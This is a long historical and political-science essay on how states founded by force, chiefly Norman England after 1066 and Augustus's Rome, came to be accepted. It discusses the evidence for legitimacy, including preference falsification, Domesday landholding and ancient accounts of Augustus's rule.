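# States founded by conquest or coup that later won durable popular acceptance

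## What acceptance means and how it can be recognized

Many governments that people now take for granted were established by force. Some began with a conquest, in which an outside armed force takes over a country's government. Others began with a coup, in which people inside the state seize the government unlawfully, usually with the help of part of its army. England's monarchs still trace their line to William of Normandy, who invaded in 1066 and dispossessed most of the English nobility. The Roman Empire grew out of Augustus's victory in a civil war. Other governments that began in similar ways never won popular acceptance and fell once their soldiers wavered. Explaining the difference requires first defining popular acceptance and identifying what evidence could show it.

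### Survival, acceptance and rightful authority

Whether a government lasts, whether its people accept it and whether it has the right to rule are separate questions. Acceptance is a widespread belief among the governed that a government has the right to rule, as distinct from fear, habit or resignation. Rightful authority means that the government actually has that right. People's belief does not by itself establish it. Scholars use "legitimacy" for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber and concerns what people believe, from a normative sense, which concerns whether power is justified. On many philosophers' accounts, a state that claims the right to rule and meets with enough acquiescence is an effective authority, but it may still lack the right it claims. David Hume thought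 long possession could supply that right, but evidence about beliefs cannot by itself show whether he was correct.

Survival is weak evidence of acceptance, because a disliked government can last a long time through repression and the co-optation of possible opponents. Gerschewski's *The three pillars of stability* (2013) attributes the endurance of autocracies to these two and to legitimation, the process of gaining support. His later *Legitimacy in Autocracies* (2018) classifies people by both belief and behaviour. Someone who opposes the regime but acts as if they favour it supports it without accepting it. His example is Syria under Hafiz al-Asad, where Lisa Wedeen found in her fieldwork that people performed a reverence for the leader that they did not feel. Gerschewski tentatively counts careerists who would serve any government as accepting the regime, which seems generous, since a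 person indifferent to who rules holds no belief about anyone's right to rule.

It also matters whether people accept the state, its regime or its current ruler. A regime is the set of rules and offices through which a government runs a state. The lecture slides *Political Support* set out a similar distinction, drawn by the political scientist David Easton, between the political community, the regime and the authorities. A South Korean student in 1975 could be patriotic and still detest both the country's constitution and its president. Gerschewski points out that coup plotters often approve of the regime and merely want to run it themselves, so a plot against a ruler need not show that anyone rejects the regime.

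David Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), objects to treating legitimacy as a matter of belief. He considers power legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and that the ruled have visibly consented, for instance by swearing an oath or voting. All of this is public, so he thinks it is a mistake to assess legitimacy by asking people whether they believe in a government's right to rule. Historians of medieval England or ancient Rome have little choice but to follow his advice, because there are no opinion polls from those periods. But he also holds that an oath binds the person who swears it whatever the motive. An oath sworn by a defeated landowner who wants to keep his estate may therefore add to legitimacy in Beetham's sense while showing almost nothing about whether the landowner accepts the new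 regime.

### Five governments that began by force

| Case | Date | How power changed hands | From whom | What the victors founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman England | 1066 | Conquest: William's invasion and victory at Hastings | King Harold II | A Norman dynasty and a new landholding class |
| Augustan Rome | 31–27 BC | Victory in civil war, then a constitutional settlement | Mark Antony, and the senatorial families who had run the Republic | The Principate, one man's rule through republican offices |
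| Meiji Japan | 1868 | Palace coup by the Satsuma and Chōshū domains, then civil war | The Tokugawa shogunate, a hereditary military government | A centralized state in the emperor's name |
| Atatürk's Turkey | 1919–1923 | A rival government in Ankara, during a war against foreign armies | The Ottoman sultan's government in Istanbul | The Republic of Turkey |
| South Korea under Park Chung-hee | 1961 | Coup by army officers | The elected government of Chang Myon | A military junta, then Park's presidency |

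"Founded" fits some of these cases loosely. The kingdom of England, the Roman state and Japan's imperial house already existed when new rulers seized them and changed the regime. South Korea's republic dates from 1948, thirteen years before Park's coup, so a Korean can accept the republic today without accepting Park. Mustafa Kemal, later Atatürk, came closest to founding a state, but not through conquest or an ordinary coup. He led a rival government while foreign troops occupied parts of the country, and he was already known as a liberator when he abolished the sultanate. All five cases are also famous partly because they lasted, so they cannot show by themselves what causes success.

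### Four mechanisms and what each predicts

Saying that a government "became legitimate" does little to explain why people accepted it. Marquez (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* that such explanations obscure several different mechanisms of obedience by giving them one name. Four mechanisms could turn a seizure of power into an accepted government, and each would leave a different pattern.

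The simplest explanation is generational replacement. Over time, people who remember the earlier order die and people who have known only the new one grow up. If this explanation is right, acceptance should rise slowly from one birth cohort to the next, in bad decades as well as good ones, and the last holdouts should be old. But younger generations do not always become more accepting. Mexico's ruling party won votes for decades because of economic growth, and Gerschewski, drawing on a study by Beatriz Magaloni, reports that a younger generation without experience of the stable years voted it out in 2000.

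Performance means what a government delivers, such as peace, income or public services. If people accept a government for its performance, acceptance should be strongest in the places and classes that gained most, and it should weaken in a recession or after a lost war. Easton distinguishes specific support, which depends on recent results, from diffuse support, a reserve of goodwill that outlasts disappointments. Contentment with rising wages does not show that people think the government has a right to rule. Continued support after wages stop rising is better evidence. Beetham goes further and argues that military governments can never acquire legitimacy, a claim for which South Korea is a fair test. He reasons that soldiers usually justify a coup by the failures of elected politicians, which leaves the principle of popular sovereignty intact and gives the soldiers no other source of authority,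 so they cannot claim to represent the people even if they serve them.

Elite co-optation means winning over people who could lead opposition by giving them offices, income or honour in the new order. If a state relies on it, members of the old elite should appear on the new payroll, revolts should come from those left out, and the well placed should stop resisting before the rest of the population does. Because they support the state in exchange for these rewards, defections should follow if the rewards stop. Co-optation can leave the wider public's attitudes unchanged, in which case it explains the state's survival but not its popular acceptance.

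Constitutionalization binds a ruler who took power by force to rules that others can enforce. This requires more than a written constitution: the ruler or a successor has to lose something under it, such as a lawsuit, a tax or an election, and abide by the loss. If these limits produce acceptance, it should grow after such losses rather than before, and former enemies should start taking their quarrels to courts and assemblies.

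These mechanisms tend to occur together. A regime that presides over forty years of growth also outlives its enemies and finds jobs for their children. Cases where some mechanisms are present without the others help separate their effects, such as a slump under a long-established regime or a province that obeyed without sharing in the gains.

### Rival explanations

People may also stay quiet without accepting their rulers because of repression or, less obviously, exhaustion after war. If repression is the cause, there should be calm where soldiers are present and unrest where they leave, and keeping the calm should take a lot of resources. Beetham observes that a government without legitimacy has only force to defend it, which is why the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell so quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them. People who have lived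 through years of fighting may put up with any ruler who ends it. Such exhaustion should be greatest at the start and then wear off, so if resistance revives when a generation not worn down by the war grows up, that would suggest exhaustion explains the earlier quiet.

Other rival explanations involve real acceptance that arises outside the four mechanisms, for example through control of schooling and memory. Beetham describes how revolutionary governments use schools to instil their beliefs in at least one new generation. The result looks like the effect of time, because in both cases the young accept what the old resented. The two can be distinguished only where people of the same age had different schooling, or where a later government changes the textbooks. A foreign threat can also rally people behind whoever commands the army, in which case support should rise and fall with the danger.

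A borrowed title is a new ruler's claim to continue or restore an older authority that people already accept. William claimed to be the chosen heir of Edward the Confessor, Augustus said he had restored the Republic, and the leaders of Japan's Meiji Restoration in 1868 said they were restoring the emperor. If such claims produced acceptance, it should have come early, before the new government had delivered anything, and mostly among people who had revered the older authority. These cases would then be poor guides for a usurper who had no older authority to invoke.

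### How a disliked ruler can look popular

The hardest problem in reading the evidence is preference falsification, which is when people publicly express support they do not feel because dissent is risky. Suppose a country has 100 adults, of whom 30 privately favour the ruler and 70 want him gone. Two of the 70 criticize him whatever the danger. Another 8 would speak out if they saw at least 5 people doing so, a further 20 if they saw 10, and the last 40 if they saw 30. With only 2 critics, nobody else joins in, and 98 per cent of adults seem to support the ruler.

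Then a bread shortage makes 3 of the cautious 8 angry enough to speak out anyway. That makes 5 critics, enough for the other 5 in that group to join them. Ten critics bring in the next 20, and 30 bring in the last 40. Visible support has dropped from 98 per cent to 30 per cent, although nobody has changed sides in private.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models how a person chooses which political position to declare publicly. The person's private position, *x*, ranges from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and *y* is the position the person declares. The person chooses *y* to maximize R(*y*) + N(1 − |*x* − *y*|). R is the reward in reputation, which grows with the share of people publicly on the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as the declared position moves away from the private one. The model omits the benefit of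 changing the government because one person's declaration hardly affects the outcome.

In three of Kuran's examples, an outside observer sees the same unanimous loyalty to the government, but the risk of collapse differs. In the first, no rumour of dissent, however large, can start a collapse. In the second, if people came to expect more than 50 per cent to side with the opposition, opposition would climb to 80 per cent. In the third, the tipping point is only 20 per cent, and beyond it everyone ends up joining the opposition. Kuran even constructs a case in which a fifth of the population holds the most hostile private view possible and still nobody speaks out.

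As historical evidence, Kuran cites well-informed people who badly misread such situations. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled one another about the chances of an uprising. The theory shows that a silent hostile majority is possible, but not that one exists in any given country, since a ruler whom people really accept would also have 98 per cent behind him.

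### Signs of acceptance, and how they mislead

Public praise is weak evidence of acceptance, so better signs are the choices people make when praise brings no reward or disloyalty carries little risk. One is obedience when the ruler has little force to compel it, as when people still pay their taxes while the army is abroad or the king is a child. Gerschewski mentions that researchers have used tax compliance and voluntary military service as signs of this kind. But people also obey out of habit, or because they expect the army to return soon, and he warns that an absence of protest is not the same as legitimacy.

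A failed attempt at restoration is stronger evidence of acceptance, because people had a chance to bring back the old order and too few took it. But the attempt may have failed only because people hated the old order or because its leader was inept. Many people may also have supported restoration but, as Kuran describes, each waited for others to act first.

Free elections let people reject a founder's party at little risk. But they are often held only after the founder is dead or out of power, so the results reflect both how people remember him and current politics. Elections that are not free can create the acceptance they appear to measure. FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (2026) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of Russian voters: news of high turnout raised trust in the government, and news of low turnout lowered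 it. The effect came from government supporters and from people who already believed the elections were honest.

Anonymous polls come closest to measuring belief directly, if respondents trust the anonymity. Where they may not, researchers use list experiments. One group of respondents gets a few harmless statements, and another gets the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for the president. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive one. Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues, in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, found that list experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022 put Vladimir Putin's support 10 to 20 percentage points below his ordinary poll ratings. But their placebo tests suggested that the technique itself lowers estimates, and on balance they concluded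 that he was probably about as popular as the polls indicated. So a gap between the two methods does not by itself prove that people are lying. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, instead look for falsification in the pattern of a respondent's answers across many questions.

For periods without polls, historians look at marriage and naming. Giving children the conquerors' names and marrying across the divide between conquerors and conquered are private choices that officials seldom dictate. But names also follow fashion and rank, and a conqueror who marries a local heiress may simply want her land. These choices most directly reflect social mixing and prestige, and a family can imitate its rulers without thinking that they have any right to rule.

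The last sign of acceptance is that legal distinctions between conquerors and natives fade, as when a law that punished killing a conqueror more heavily than killing a native falls out of use. This suggests that the two peoples no longer live as occupier and occupied. It may equally mean that officials could no longer tell them apart, or that the crown had found a simpler way to collect its fines.

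## England after 1066: the evidence of land, law and marriage

Edward the Confessor, king of England, died childless in January 1066, and Harold, the richest of his earls, took the throne. Duke William of Normandy, who claimed that Edward had promised him the succession, invaded that autumn and won the battle of Hastings, where Harold died. The nobles and bishops left in London chose Edgar, a fourteen-year-old from the old royal family, as king, but they gave in after William's army devastated the countryside around the city. According to one version of the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, quoted on the military history website Weapons and Warfare, they submitted "out of necessity". William of Poitiers, the new king's chaplain, wrote that the bishops and leading men begged him to take the crown, which he did on Christmas Day. Both accounts could be right, since people facing a hostile army may well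 beg, but neither shows that they thought William was entitled to rule.

William's claim to be Edward's heir won him little acceptance at first. Revolts began in 1067 and continued into the early 1070s. The most dangerous were in the north, where people had already risen in 1065 against an earl Edward had appointed. In the winter of 1069–70 William's troops burned crops and villages across Yorkshire, and many people starved. Baxter and Lewis found in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086* (2019) that the county's estates lost two thirds of their value between 1066 and 1086.

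After 1072 William spent about three quarters of his time in Normandy, and England mostly stayed quiet. This quiet may not show acceptance, because his barons held England from castles and most people who could have led a revolt were dead, abroad or landless. A story by the monk Ælnoth of Canterbury suggests that some people still doubted English loyalty in the 1080s. Ælnoth wrote that when the king of Denmark was planning an invasion, William feared that the English would support it and ordered them to shave their beards and dress like Frenchmen to deceive the invaders. Gillingham (2005), in *Problems of Integration within the Lands Ruled by the Norman and Angevin Kings*, considers the story unreliable.

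### Who held the land in 1086

Domesday Book, the survey that William ordered in 1085, records the holder and value of almost every estate in England south of the River Tees in 1066 and 1086. Baxter and Lewis are trying to identify all the holders. The survey lists about 29,000 properties but only about 1,800 personal names, so it is often hard to tell whether the Godwine at one manor is also the Godwine at the next. Baxter and Lewis are more willing to treat two entries as the same person if the name is rare, if the manors are close together or if the same Norman later took over both. They grade their confidence from A (certain) to E (slightly more likely than not), with F for a guess. They have not yet graded many of the smaller holders, so the national totals are provisional. Their estimates for King Edward and his queen, though, are within about 1 per cent of figures that other historians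 reached independently.

The "value" of an estate was the yearly income its lord could expect from it, excluding what the peasants kept. In 1066 the king and 46 other people received 45 per cent of this income, and 63 people received half. An invader could therefore seize half the country's landed income by displacing a few dozen families. By 1086 William had doubled the income of the royal estates, and about 150 people controlled nine tenths of the country's landed wealth.

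Baxter and Lewis found 44 English laypeople among the tenants-in-chief (those who held land directly from the king) listed individually in Domesday Book. Their land was worth £1,914 a year, or 2.5 per cent of the national total of £76,817. Two of them, Edward of Salisbury and Swein of Essex, held about half of this land by value. Edgar, whom the Londoners chose as king in 1066, had land worth £10.

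Many more English people held land from Norman lords. The historian Hugh Thomas estimated that there were 800 to 1,300 named English landholders of all kinds in 1086, who together held about 4 per cent of landed wealth. Baxter and Lewis's wider count is higher. The table excludes land that each group had granted to its own tenants.

| English landholders in 1086 | People | Yearly value | Share of total |
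|---|---|---|---|
| Lay tenants-in-chief listed individually | 44 | £1,515 | 2.0% |
| Bishops, abbots and other religious | 15 | £2,335 | 3.0% |
| Minor royal servants | 376 | £886 | 1.2% |
| Tenants of other lords | 1,177 | £1,498 | 2.0% |
| All | 1,612 | £6,234 | 8.1% |

Without the clergy and nuns, the total falls to about 5 per cent, close to Thomas's figure. Baxter and Lewis also count anyone who had lived in England in Edward's reign as English, as William's legislation did. Their list therefore includes Bishop Osbern of Exeter, one of its richest churchmen, who was a Norman and William's cousin.

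By any of these counts, William replaced the top elite instead of co-opting it. He had first tried co-optation, letting several English earls keep their titles and marrying his niece Judith to one of them, Waltheof. But the earls rebelled, and he had Waltheof beheaded in 1076. He had no plan for re-employing the displaced nobles, as Japan's government later had for its samurai. In 1086 all the important landholders swore loyalty to him at Salisbury, but by then nearly all of them were newcomers, so the oath is very weak evidence of whether the English accepted him.

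Gratitude for good government is also unlikely to explain the early quiet in the countryside. In Baxter and Lewis's figures, the number of people with land worth less than £1 a year, mostly free peasants, fell from about 34,000 to about 3,200. Most of the rest survived but fell into dependence on a lord, and many probably paid higher rents.

### Where the Normans did co-opt the English

Lower down the social scale, the Normans needed English help. Terao's study of the English under William, *ウィリアム征服王治世におけるイングランド人* (寺尾, 2006), describes how Norman lords leased estates to English managers, who wanted a Norman's protection in unsafe times. Thomas found that many of the English landholders of 1086 had not been landowners before the Conquest. They owed their position to the new order, so the Normans were co-opting people on their way up rather than the old nobility. The rewards were small. The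 1,177 English tenants of other lords had on average little more than £1 a year each.

Richard fitzNigel, treasurer to Henry II, described the bargain about a century later in *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, a handbook on royal finance (Fordham University hosts a translation online). English people who had not fought against William could earn land by serving a Norman lord, but they kept it only as long as the lord pleased. When lords began to evict them, they complained to the king that they would have to go abroad. The king's council decided that they could keep whatever they had obtained from their lords by lawful agreement, but could claim nothing by inheritance from before the Conquest. FitzNigel approved because the English would now have to win their lords' favour through devoted service. The translation's introduction warns that he is sometimes weak on the origins of institutions,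 and the council may be a legend. But this kind of bargain fits the many new English landholders in Domesday Book.

The towns got better terms. In a short writ to London, William promised the citizens the same laws they had under King Edward and assured them that every child would inherit from its father. English moneyers kept striking the king's coins.

English clergy could make a living under the Normans, but few could rise. Eadmer, a monk of Canterbury, complained in about 1120 that no merit could help an Englishman to high office. The historian William of Malmesbury wrote in 1125 that no Englishman was an earl, a bishop or an abbot. Monks like these had a personal grievance and wrote most of the histories, so the surviving record may overstate how bitter other English people were.

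Marriage linked English and Norman families. Gillingham finds no sign that the kings tried to turn the English into Normans, but they did not forbid marriage between the peoples either. Malmesbury, who had both English and Norman ancestors, thought the Normans unusually willing to marry people they had conquered. The settlers' children soon learned English, and ambitious English people learned French. The courtier Walter Map later credited Henry I (reigned 1100–1135) with making peace by arranging such marriages, but Gillingham knows of no evidence that Henry pursued this policy among his barons.

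### The murder fine and the date of the fusion

The law on secret killings long distinguished between the two peoples. According to fitzNigel, English people ambushed Normans in woods and remote places after the Conquest, and years of torture and reprisals did not stop them. The crown therefore began to fine the whole hundred, or district, where a Norman was secretly killed, unless its people produced the killer. FitzNigel mentions fines of up to £44, more than the yearly value of the land that most English tenants-in-chief held in 1086. A hundred could also escape the fine by proving that the victim was English, a procedure called presentment of Englishry.

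FitzNigel wrote that by the late 1170s the English and Normans had lived together and intermarried for so long that, among free people, one could hardly tell them apart. Whether a secret killing counted as murder had once depended on the victim's descent, but it was coming to depend on status. Officials now treated almost every such killing as murder unless there was proof that the victim was a villein, an unfree peasant who could not leave without the lord's permission.

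FitzNigel was hardly a neutral witness. The crown collected more money if it presumed that any free victim might be Norman, and he and the other officials who sat at the exchequer were exempt from the fine. The money may also explain why the rule lasted so long. People in Kent were still objecting before the king's judges to presentment of Englishry in 1313, and Parliament abolished it only in 1340, more than 150 years after fitzNigel described the distinction as nearly meaningless. The date of abolition is therefore weak evidence of when the peoples merged.

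Literature is a better guide. In the late 1130s Geoffrey Gaimar wrote a verse history of the English in French, the conquerors' language. He criticized William and treated Hereward, who had led resistance in the Fens, as a hero. Gillingham thinks this shows that the settlers' descendants were beginning to see the English past as their own, and he dates the merging of free Normans and English to the later twelfth century. Thomas similarly thinks hostility lasted well into that century and the distinction broke down by its end. The merged people called themselves English, although writers still described their kings as Normans in the 1190s.

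Greenwald (2017) argues in *The Battle of the Standard (1138)* that assimilation had not happened by August 1138, when an army of Yorkshire barons, Flemish mercenaries and English parish levies fought the Scots. The argument relies partly on accounts by Henry of Huntingdon and Aelred of Rievaulx, written within about fifteen years of the battle, in which the commanders praise Norman victories and Norman superiority. But in the 1160s Aelred described Henry II as the cornerstone joining an English wall to a Norman one. Aelred stressed Norman descent in a battle speech and shared Englishness when praising a king, so each passage may reflect its occasion as much as its date. Free English and Normans probably merged into one people between the 1130s and the 1170s, three or four generations after Hastings.

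The passing of generations does not alone explain this timing. By 1125 hardly anyone who had been an adult in 1066 was still alive, yet Malmesbury wrote that newcomers were gnawing at England's vitals and that he saw no hope of change.

The behaviour of the English in wars is more direct evidence of acceptance than their fusion with the Normans. In 1088, when many Norman barons rebelled against William's son William II, the English fought for the king. They may have done so in exchange for his promise of better laws and lower taxes, which he soon broke. Another hint of acceptance is the battle of 1138, in which the people of northern England joined Norman barons against the Scottish king David, even though he descended through his mother from the old English royal house. But David was not claiming the English throne, and Greenwald thinks the northerners were defending themselves.

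### Who is missing from the record

FitzNigel limited his remark to free people, which left out a large part of the rural population. No villein recorded what he thought of the king's right to rule, and the clerics who wrote the chronicles had little reason to ask. FitzNigel reports that crowds of peasants came to Henry I's court, or stopped him on the road and held out their ploughs, to protest at having to carry food long distances to the royal household. Henry had them pay in money instead. The peasants evidently thought that complaining to him could help, but people also petition rulers whose right they doubt.

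The Conquest may have helped the poorest by curbing the slave trade. Malmesbury believed that William had suppressed it, and Lawrence of Durham, a twelfth-century poet, wrote that foreign lords treated the English better in this respect than the English had treated themselves. The Jews, who came to England from France after the Conquest, were not accepted into the new nation, although the descendants of the other French-speaking settlers had become English by about 1190. Religion barred the Jews from intermarriage. Rioters attacked their communities in several towns in 1190, and Edward I expelled them in 1290.

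### Charters before and after acceptance

Henry I took the throne in August 1100 while his elder brother Robert was still returning from a crusade. He needed supporters quickly, so he issued a coronation charter promising to give up his predecessor's "evil customs", to charge barons' heirs only a just sum for their inheritance and to restore the law of King Edward as his father had amended it. He also cancelled outstanding murder fines. In November he married Matilda, a sister of the king of Scots and a descendant of the old English kings.

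Neither the charter nor the marriage had much visible effect on acceptance at the time. The charter provided no means of enforcement, and Henry broke many of its promises, so it hardly counts as constitutionalization. Malmesbury reports that people mocked the royal couple as Godric and Godgiva, two plainly English names. Aelred described their marriage as the start of a reconciliation only in the 1160s, when their grandson Henry II was king.

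The survival of English law may have mattered more. Gillingham points out that because William claimed to be Edward's lawful heir, he kept the kingdom in being and presented himself as upholding its laws. French lords held their estates under the law of England, and separate laws for the conquerors and the English were unusual. The juries that gave evidence for Domesday Book were half French and half English. The Normans also kept the shires, and John Hudson explains in the BBC article *National identity* that kings and aristocrats continued to do business in the shire courts. Practice often fell short of the law. According to the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle for 1087, the more people talked about just laws, the more unlawful things they did. Even so, the French and English shared courts long before anyone could make the king obey the law.

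The first serious attempt to do that came in June 1215, when rebel barons forced King John to agree to Magna Carta. He promised not to imprison free men or take their property except by the lawful judgment of their equals or the law of the land. He also agreed that 25 barons could seize his castles if he broke his word. The barons used Henry I's charter as a precedent, but they complained about John's taxes and his abuse of justice, not about the Conquest. Many of them descended from the conquerors. Within weeks John had persuaded the pope to annul the agreement, and civil war followed.

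Magna Carta was issued about forty years after fitzNigel described free people as indistinguishable, too late to have caused that fusion, but it may have helped to keep the monarchy accepted. John died in October 1216, when rebels and a French prince held much of the country, and left the throne to his nine-year-old son, Henry III. The boy's guardians reissued the charter without the clause on the 25 barons, and many rebels came over to him. Some did so because John was dead and others because the French were losing, so the charter can explain only part of the shift. Later parliaments continued to invoke it. *Statute the Fifth (1351)*, for example, cited it in forbidding imprisonment or the loss of a freehold except by law.

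### The Norman yoke

By the seventeenth century nobody could have sorted the population into Normans and English by descent, but the Conquest again became a political grievance. During the quarrels between the Stuart kings and their parliaments, critics of the crown argued that the English had been free until William imposed a "Norman yoke" of kings, lords and oppressive laws. The judge Edward Coke argued instead that the common law was older than the Conquest and had survived it, so the king was bound by it. The Levellers, who wanted a much wider franchise, thought less of the surviving law, and a 1646 pamphlet usually attributed to one of them, Richard Overton, called Magna Carta "a beggarly thing".

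Gerrard Winstanley, whose Diggers began farming common land in 1649, took the argument furthest. He regarded Charles I as William's successor and the lords of manors as heirs of William's officers. Parliament had just executed Charles, so Winstanley believed that the lords' titles to the land had ended with his death and that the common people could take it back.

These writers lived centuries after the Conquest, and many of them must have had Norman ancestors. They invoked the Conquest because they had current grievances over rents, tithes and royal power, and because it was common knowledge that the crown's title went back to a battle. Winstanley's movement collapsed within about a year, and people celebrated widely when the monarchy returned in 1660.

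## Rome under Augustus: the evidence of ancient writers and a failed restoration

Octavian, whom the Senate later named Augustus, took over his own state. He had to get Romans to accept rule by one man, whereas William had to reconcile a conquered people to foreign lords. For about four and a half centuries, Romans had elected two consuls each year to head the government, under the guidance of the Senate, a council of former officials. Most Romans detested the idea of a king. After Julius Caesar made himself dictator for life, a group of senators stabbed him to death in March 44 BC.

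Octavian, Caesar's great-nephew and adopted son, was then 18. He raised a private army, forced his way into the consulship and joined Mark Antony and Lepidus in a three-man emergency government, the triumvirate. They published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, a practice called proscription. Appian wrote in *Civil Wars* that the violence after Caesar's murder struck great numbers of senators and knights, the wealthy class just below the senators. Octavian and Antony defeated Caesar's assassins at Philippi in 42 BC. Octavian then got rid of his remaining rivals one at a time, ending with Antony, whom he beat at Actium in 31 BC. Within a year he controlled every Roman army.

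### The settlements of 27 and 23 BC

In January 27 BC Octavian announced that he was handing the state back to the Senate and people. They gave him the name Augustus and command of a large group of provinces. Cassius Dio, a senator writing in the early third century, says in his *Roman History* that Augustus kept the provinces that had enemies on their borders or might revolt, including Gaul, most of Spain, Syria and Egypt, and left the peaceful ones to the Senate. Augustus said he was sparing the senators danger and hardship, but Dio thought his real purpose was to be the only man with soldiers. Dio's claim is slightly exaggerated, since he himself mentions a governor of Macedonia, one of the Senate's provinces, who fought a war a few years later.

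Augustus also held one of the two consulships every year until he resigned it in 23 BC. Cassius Dio records that he then received, for life, authority over every provincial governor and the powers of a tribune, an official who protected the common people. A tribune could veto any other official's actions, and the law treated an injury to him as sacrilege. Augustus never took the office itself. Elections, consuls and Senate meetings continued, and the consulship he gave up went to Lucius Sestius, who had fought for Caesar's assassin Brutus and still kept portraits of him.

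### Augustus's own account

Augustus defended this arrangement in *Res Gestae*, a list of his achievements that was inscribed on bronze near his tomb and survives in a copy on a temple wall in Ankara. In section 34 he wrote that he had held absolute control by universal consent and had transferred the republic to the Senate and people. After that, he said, he surpassed everyone in *auctoritas* (older translations have "rank"), the personal standing that leads others to follow a man's advice, but had no more power than his colleagues in any office. His claim about equal power is true only in a narrow sense, because the other consul had the same legal powers when Augustus was consul, but Augustus alone combined them with command of most of the army and the power to veto other officials and overrule governors.

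In his own account, Augustus listed his ten years as a triumvir but omitted the proscriptions. He claimed to have spared all citizens who asked for pardon, although ancient writers describe executions after his victories at Philippi and Perusia. Milestone Documents' *Deeds of the Divine Augustus* points out that he called his opponents a faction, pirates or assassins, although they, like him, held commands from the Senate. Still, the text shows what he thought Romans wanted to hear. He boasted of refusing the dictatorship and of all Italy voluntarily swearing allegiance to him, so he evidently expected readers to dislike sole rule and to care about consent.

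By Augustus's own figures in sections 15 to 17, he paid at least 500 million sesterces in cash to the ordinary people of the city of Rome, when a legionary earned 900 a year. He spent about three times as much, some 1,550 million, on land, cash and pensions for soldiers and veterans. The poor received their cash in occasional gifts of 240 to 400 sesterces a man. Ancient Roman History 31-14's *Augustus and the Plebs* estimates that a gift of this size would not lift anyone out of poverty but would make an enormous difference in the year it came. About 200,000 men also received free grain.

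The soldiers' money included 170 million for a new military treasury, which paid a bonus to men who had served twenty years or more. Veterans had previously depended on their general to get them land, which gave them a reason to follow him into civil war. Augustus does not mention that he imposed Rome's first inheritance tax on citizens to help pay for the army. According to a Macmillan textbook, the tax angered the rich.

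### Tacitus and Syme on the governing class

Tacitus, in *Annals*, written about a century after Augustus's death, described these payments less favorably. He says that Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts, the populace with cheap grain and everyone with peace, while he gradually took over the functions of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws. Nobody opposed him, because the boldest men had died in battle or in the proscriptions, and the more servile the surviving nobles were, the more wealth and promotion they gained. The provinces did not mind the change, since they had suffered from the rivalries and greed of the men the Senate sent to govern them.

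Tacitus thus mentions performance, elite co-optation, repression and exhaustion, but doesn't say how much each mattered. He saw much of the result as submission rather than acceptance. When Augustus died in AD 14 and his stepson Tiberius succeeded him, Tacitus says, senators controlled their expressions so as not to look pleased at the death or sorry about the successor. This clearly describes preference falsification, but Tacitus had been a senator under the tyrannical emperor Domitian and may have read his own experience back into the earlier period. He also reports what Augustus's defenders said: one man's rule was the only cure for civil war, citizens had the protection of law, and he had seldom used force. Tacitus then gives the critics' case at greater length.

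Ronald Syme, in *The Roman Revolution* (1939), built on the hostile view by tracing the careers, marriages and alliances of leading Romans. He argued that Augustus led a faction that used the civil wars to replace the old governing class, largely with men from the towns of Italy. Syme observed that when men who have won power by revolution start to champion orderly government, "they do not surrender anything". In a later essay, *Oligarchy at Rome*, he noted that the Senate kept supplying magistrates and governors while its membership changed, and that a few of the oldest families, such as the Claudii and the Fabii, lasted into the first dynasty of emperors. So Augustus replaced part of the top elite and co-opted another part, whereas William's attempt to co-opt the English earls failed.

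Syme's method works only for people who left a record of offices and marriages. When the hosts of one of his lectures chose the title "The Government and the Governed", he told the audience that he would rather discuss only the governing class. His account can explain why ambitious men worked for Augustus, but it can't show whether a baker in Rome thought Augustus had any right to rule.

### The crowds of 22 BC

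Other historians think ordinary Romans did support Augustus. In an interview with Five Books, T. P. Wiseman calls him "primarily a populist politician", whom the people empowered to stop the old oligarchy from returning. Rutledge (2021) argues in *Princeps as popularis* that Augustus worked hard for popular support, partly as a counterweight to the senators.

The best evidence for this view comes from 22 BC, the year after Augustus resigned the consulship. Cassius Dio writes that flood, plague and famine struck, and people in Rome blamed them on his no longer being consul. A crowd shut the senators in their meeting place and threatened to burn it down unless they voted to make him dictator. The crowd then took the symbols of the office to Augustus, who agreed to manage the grain supply but tore his clothes and refused the dictatorship. Dio thought he refused because he already had more power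 than a dictator and wanted to avoid the hatred the title would arouse. *Res Gestae* confirms the offer and the refusal. *Augustus, the Roman Plebs and the Dictatorship 22 BCE and Beyond* (2021) treats the scene as evidence both of the image Augustus wanted to project and of how the people regarded his rule.

Hungry people trusted Augustus to supply grain, so performance explains part of their support. But they could have asked for grain alone, and they also threatened senators to get him an office. More riots followed while he was abroad. In 21 and 19 BC voters kept a consulship open for him, he declined it, and the contest to fill it turned violent, with several murders in 19. Dio remarks that the people quarrelled when Augustus was away and were afraid when he was present, so his presence kept order partly through fear. Yet the crowd did not demand that he give up power in any of these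 riots.

Some of the better-off did oppose him. Also in 22 BC, Fannius Caepio and others plotted against Augustus and fled before their trial. The jury convicted them by secret ballot, but some jurors voted to acquit, revealing dissent that senators were unlikely to express aloud. Augustus then had a law passed that required an open and unanimous vote to convict absent defendants.

Augustus may have understood how little public displays of loyalty proved. According to Dio, people offered in 19 BC to swear to obey whatever laws he proposed. He declined the oath because he thought they would keep a law they agreed with anyway and would ignore any other, even if they gave ten thousand guarantees.

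### How many people remembered the Republic

Tacitus wrote of Rome at the end of Augustus's life, "How few were left who had seen the republic!" No surviving census gives the ages of Romans in AD 14, so historians can test this only roughly, using model life tables, which estimate the chance of dying at each age from better-documented populations. The historian Bruce Frier chose the Model West Level 3 table for Rome. Its life expectancy at birth is 25 years for women and nearly 23 for men, close to what about 300 census returns from Roman Egypt suggest.

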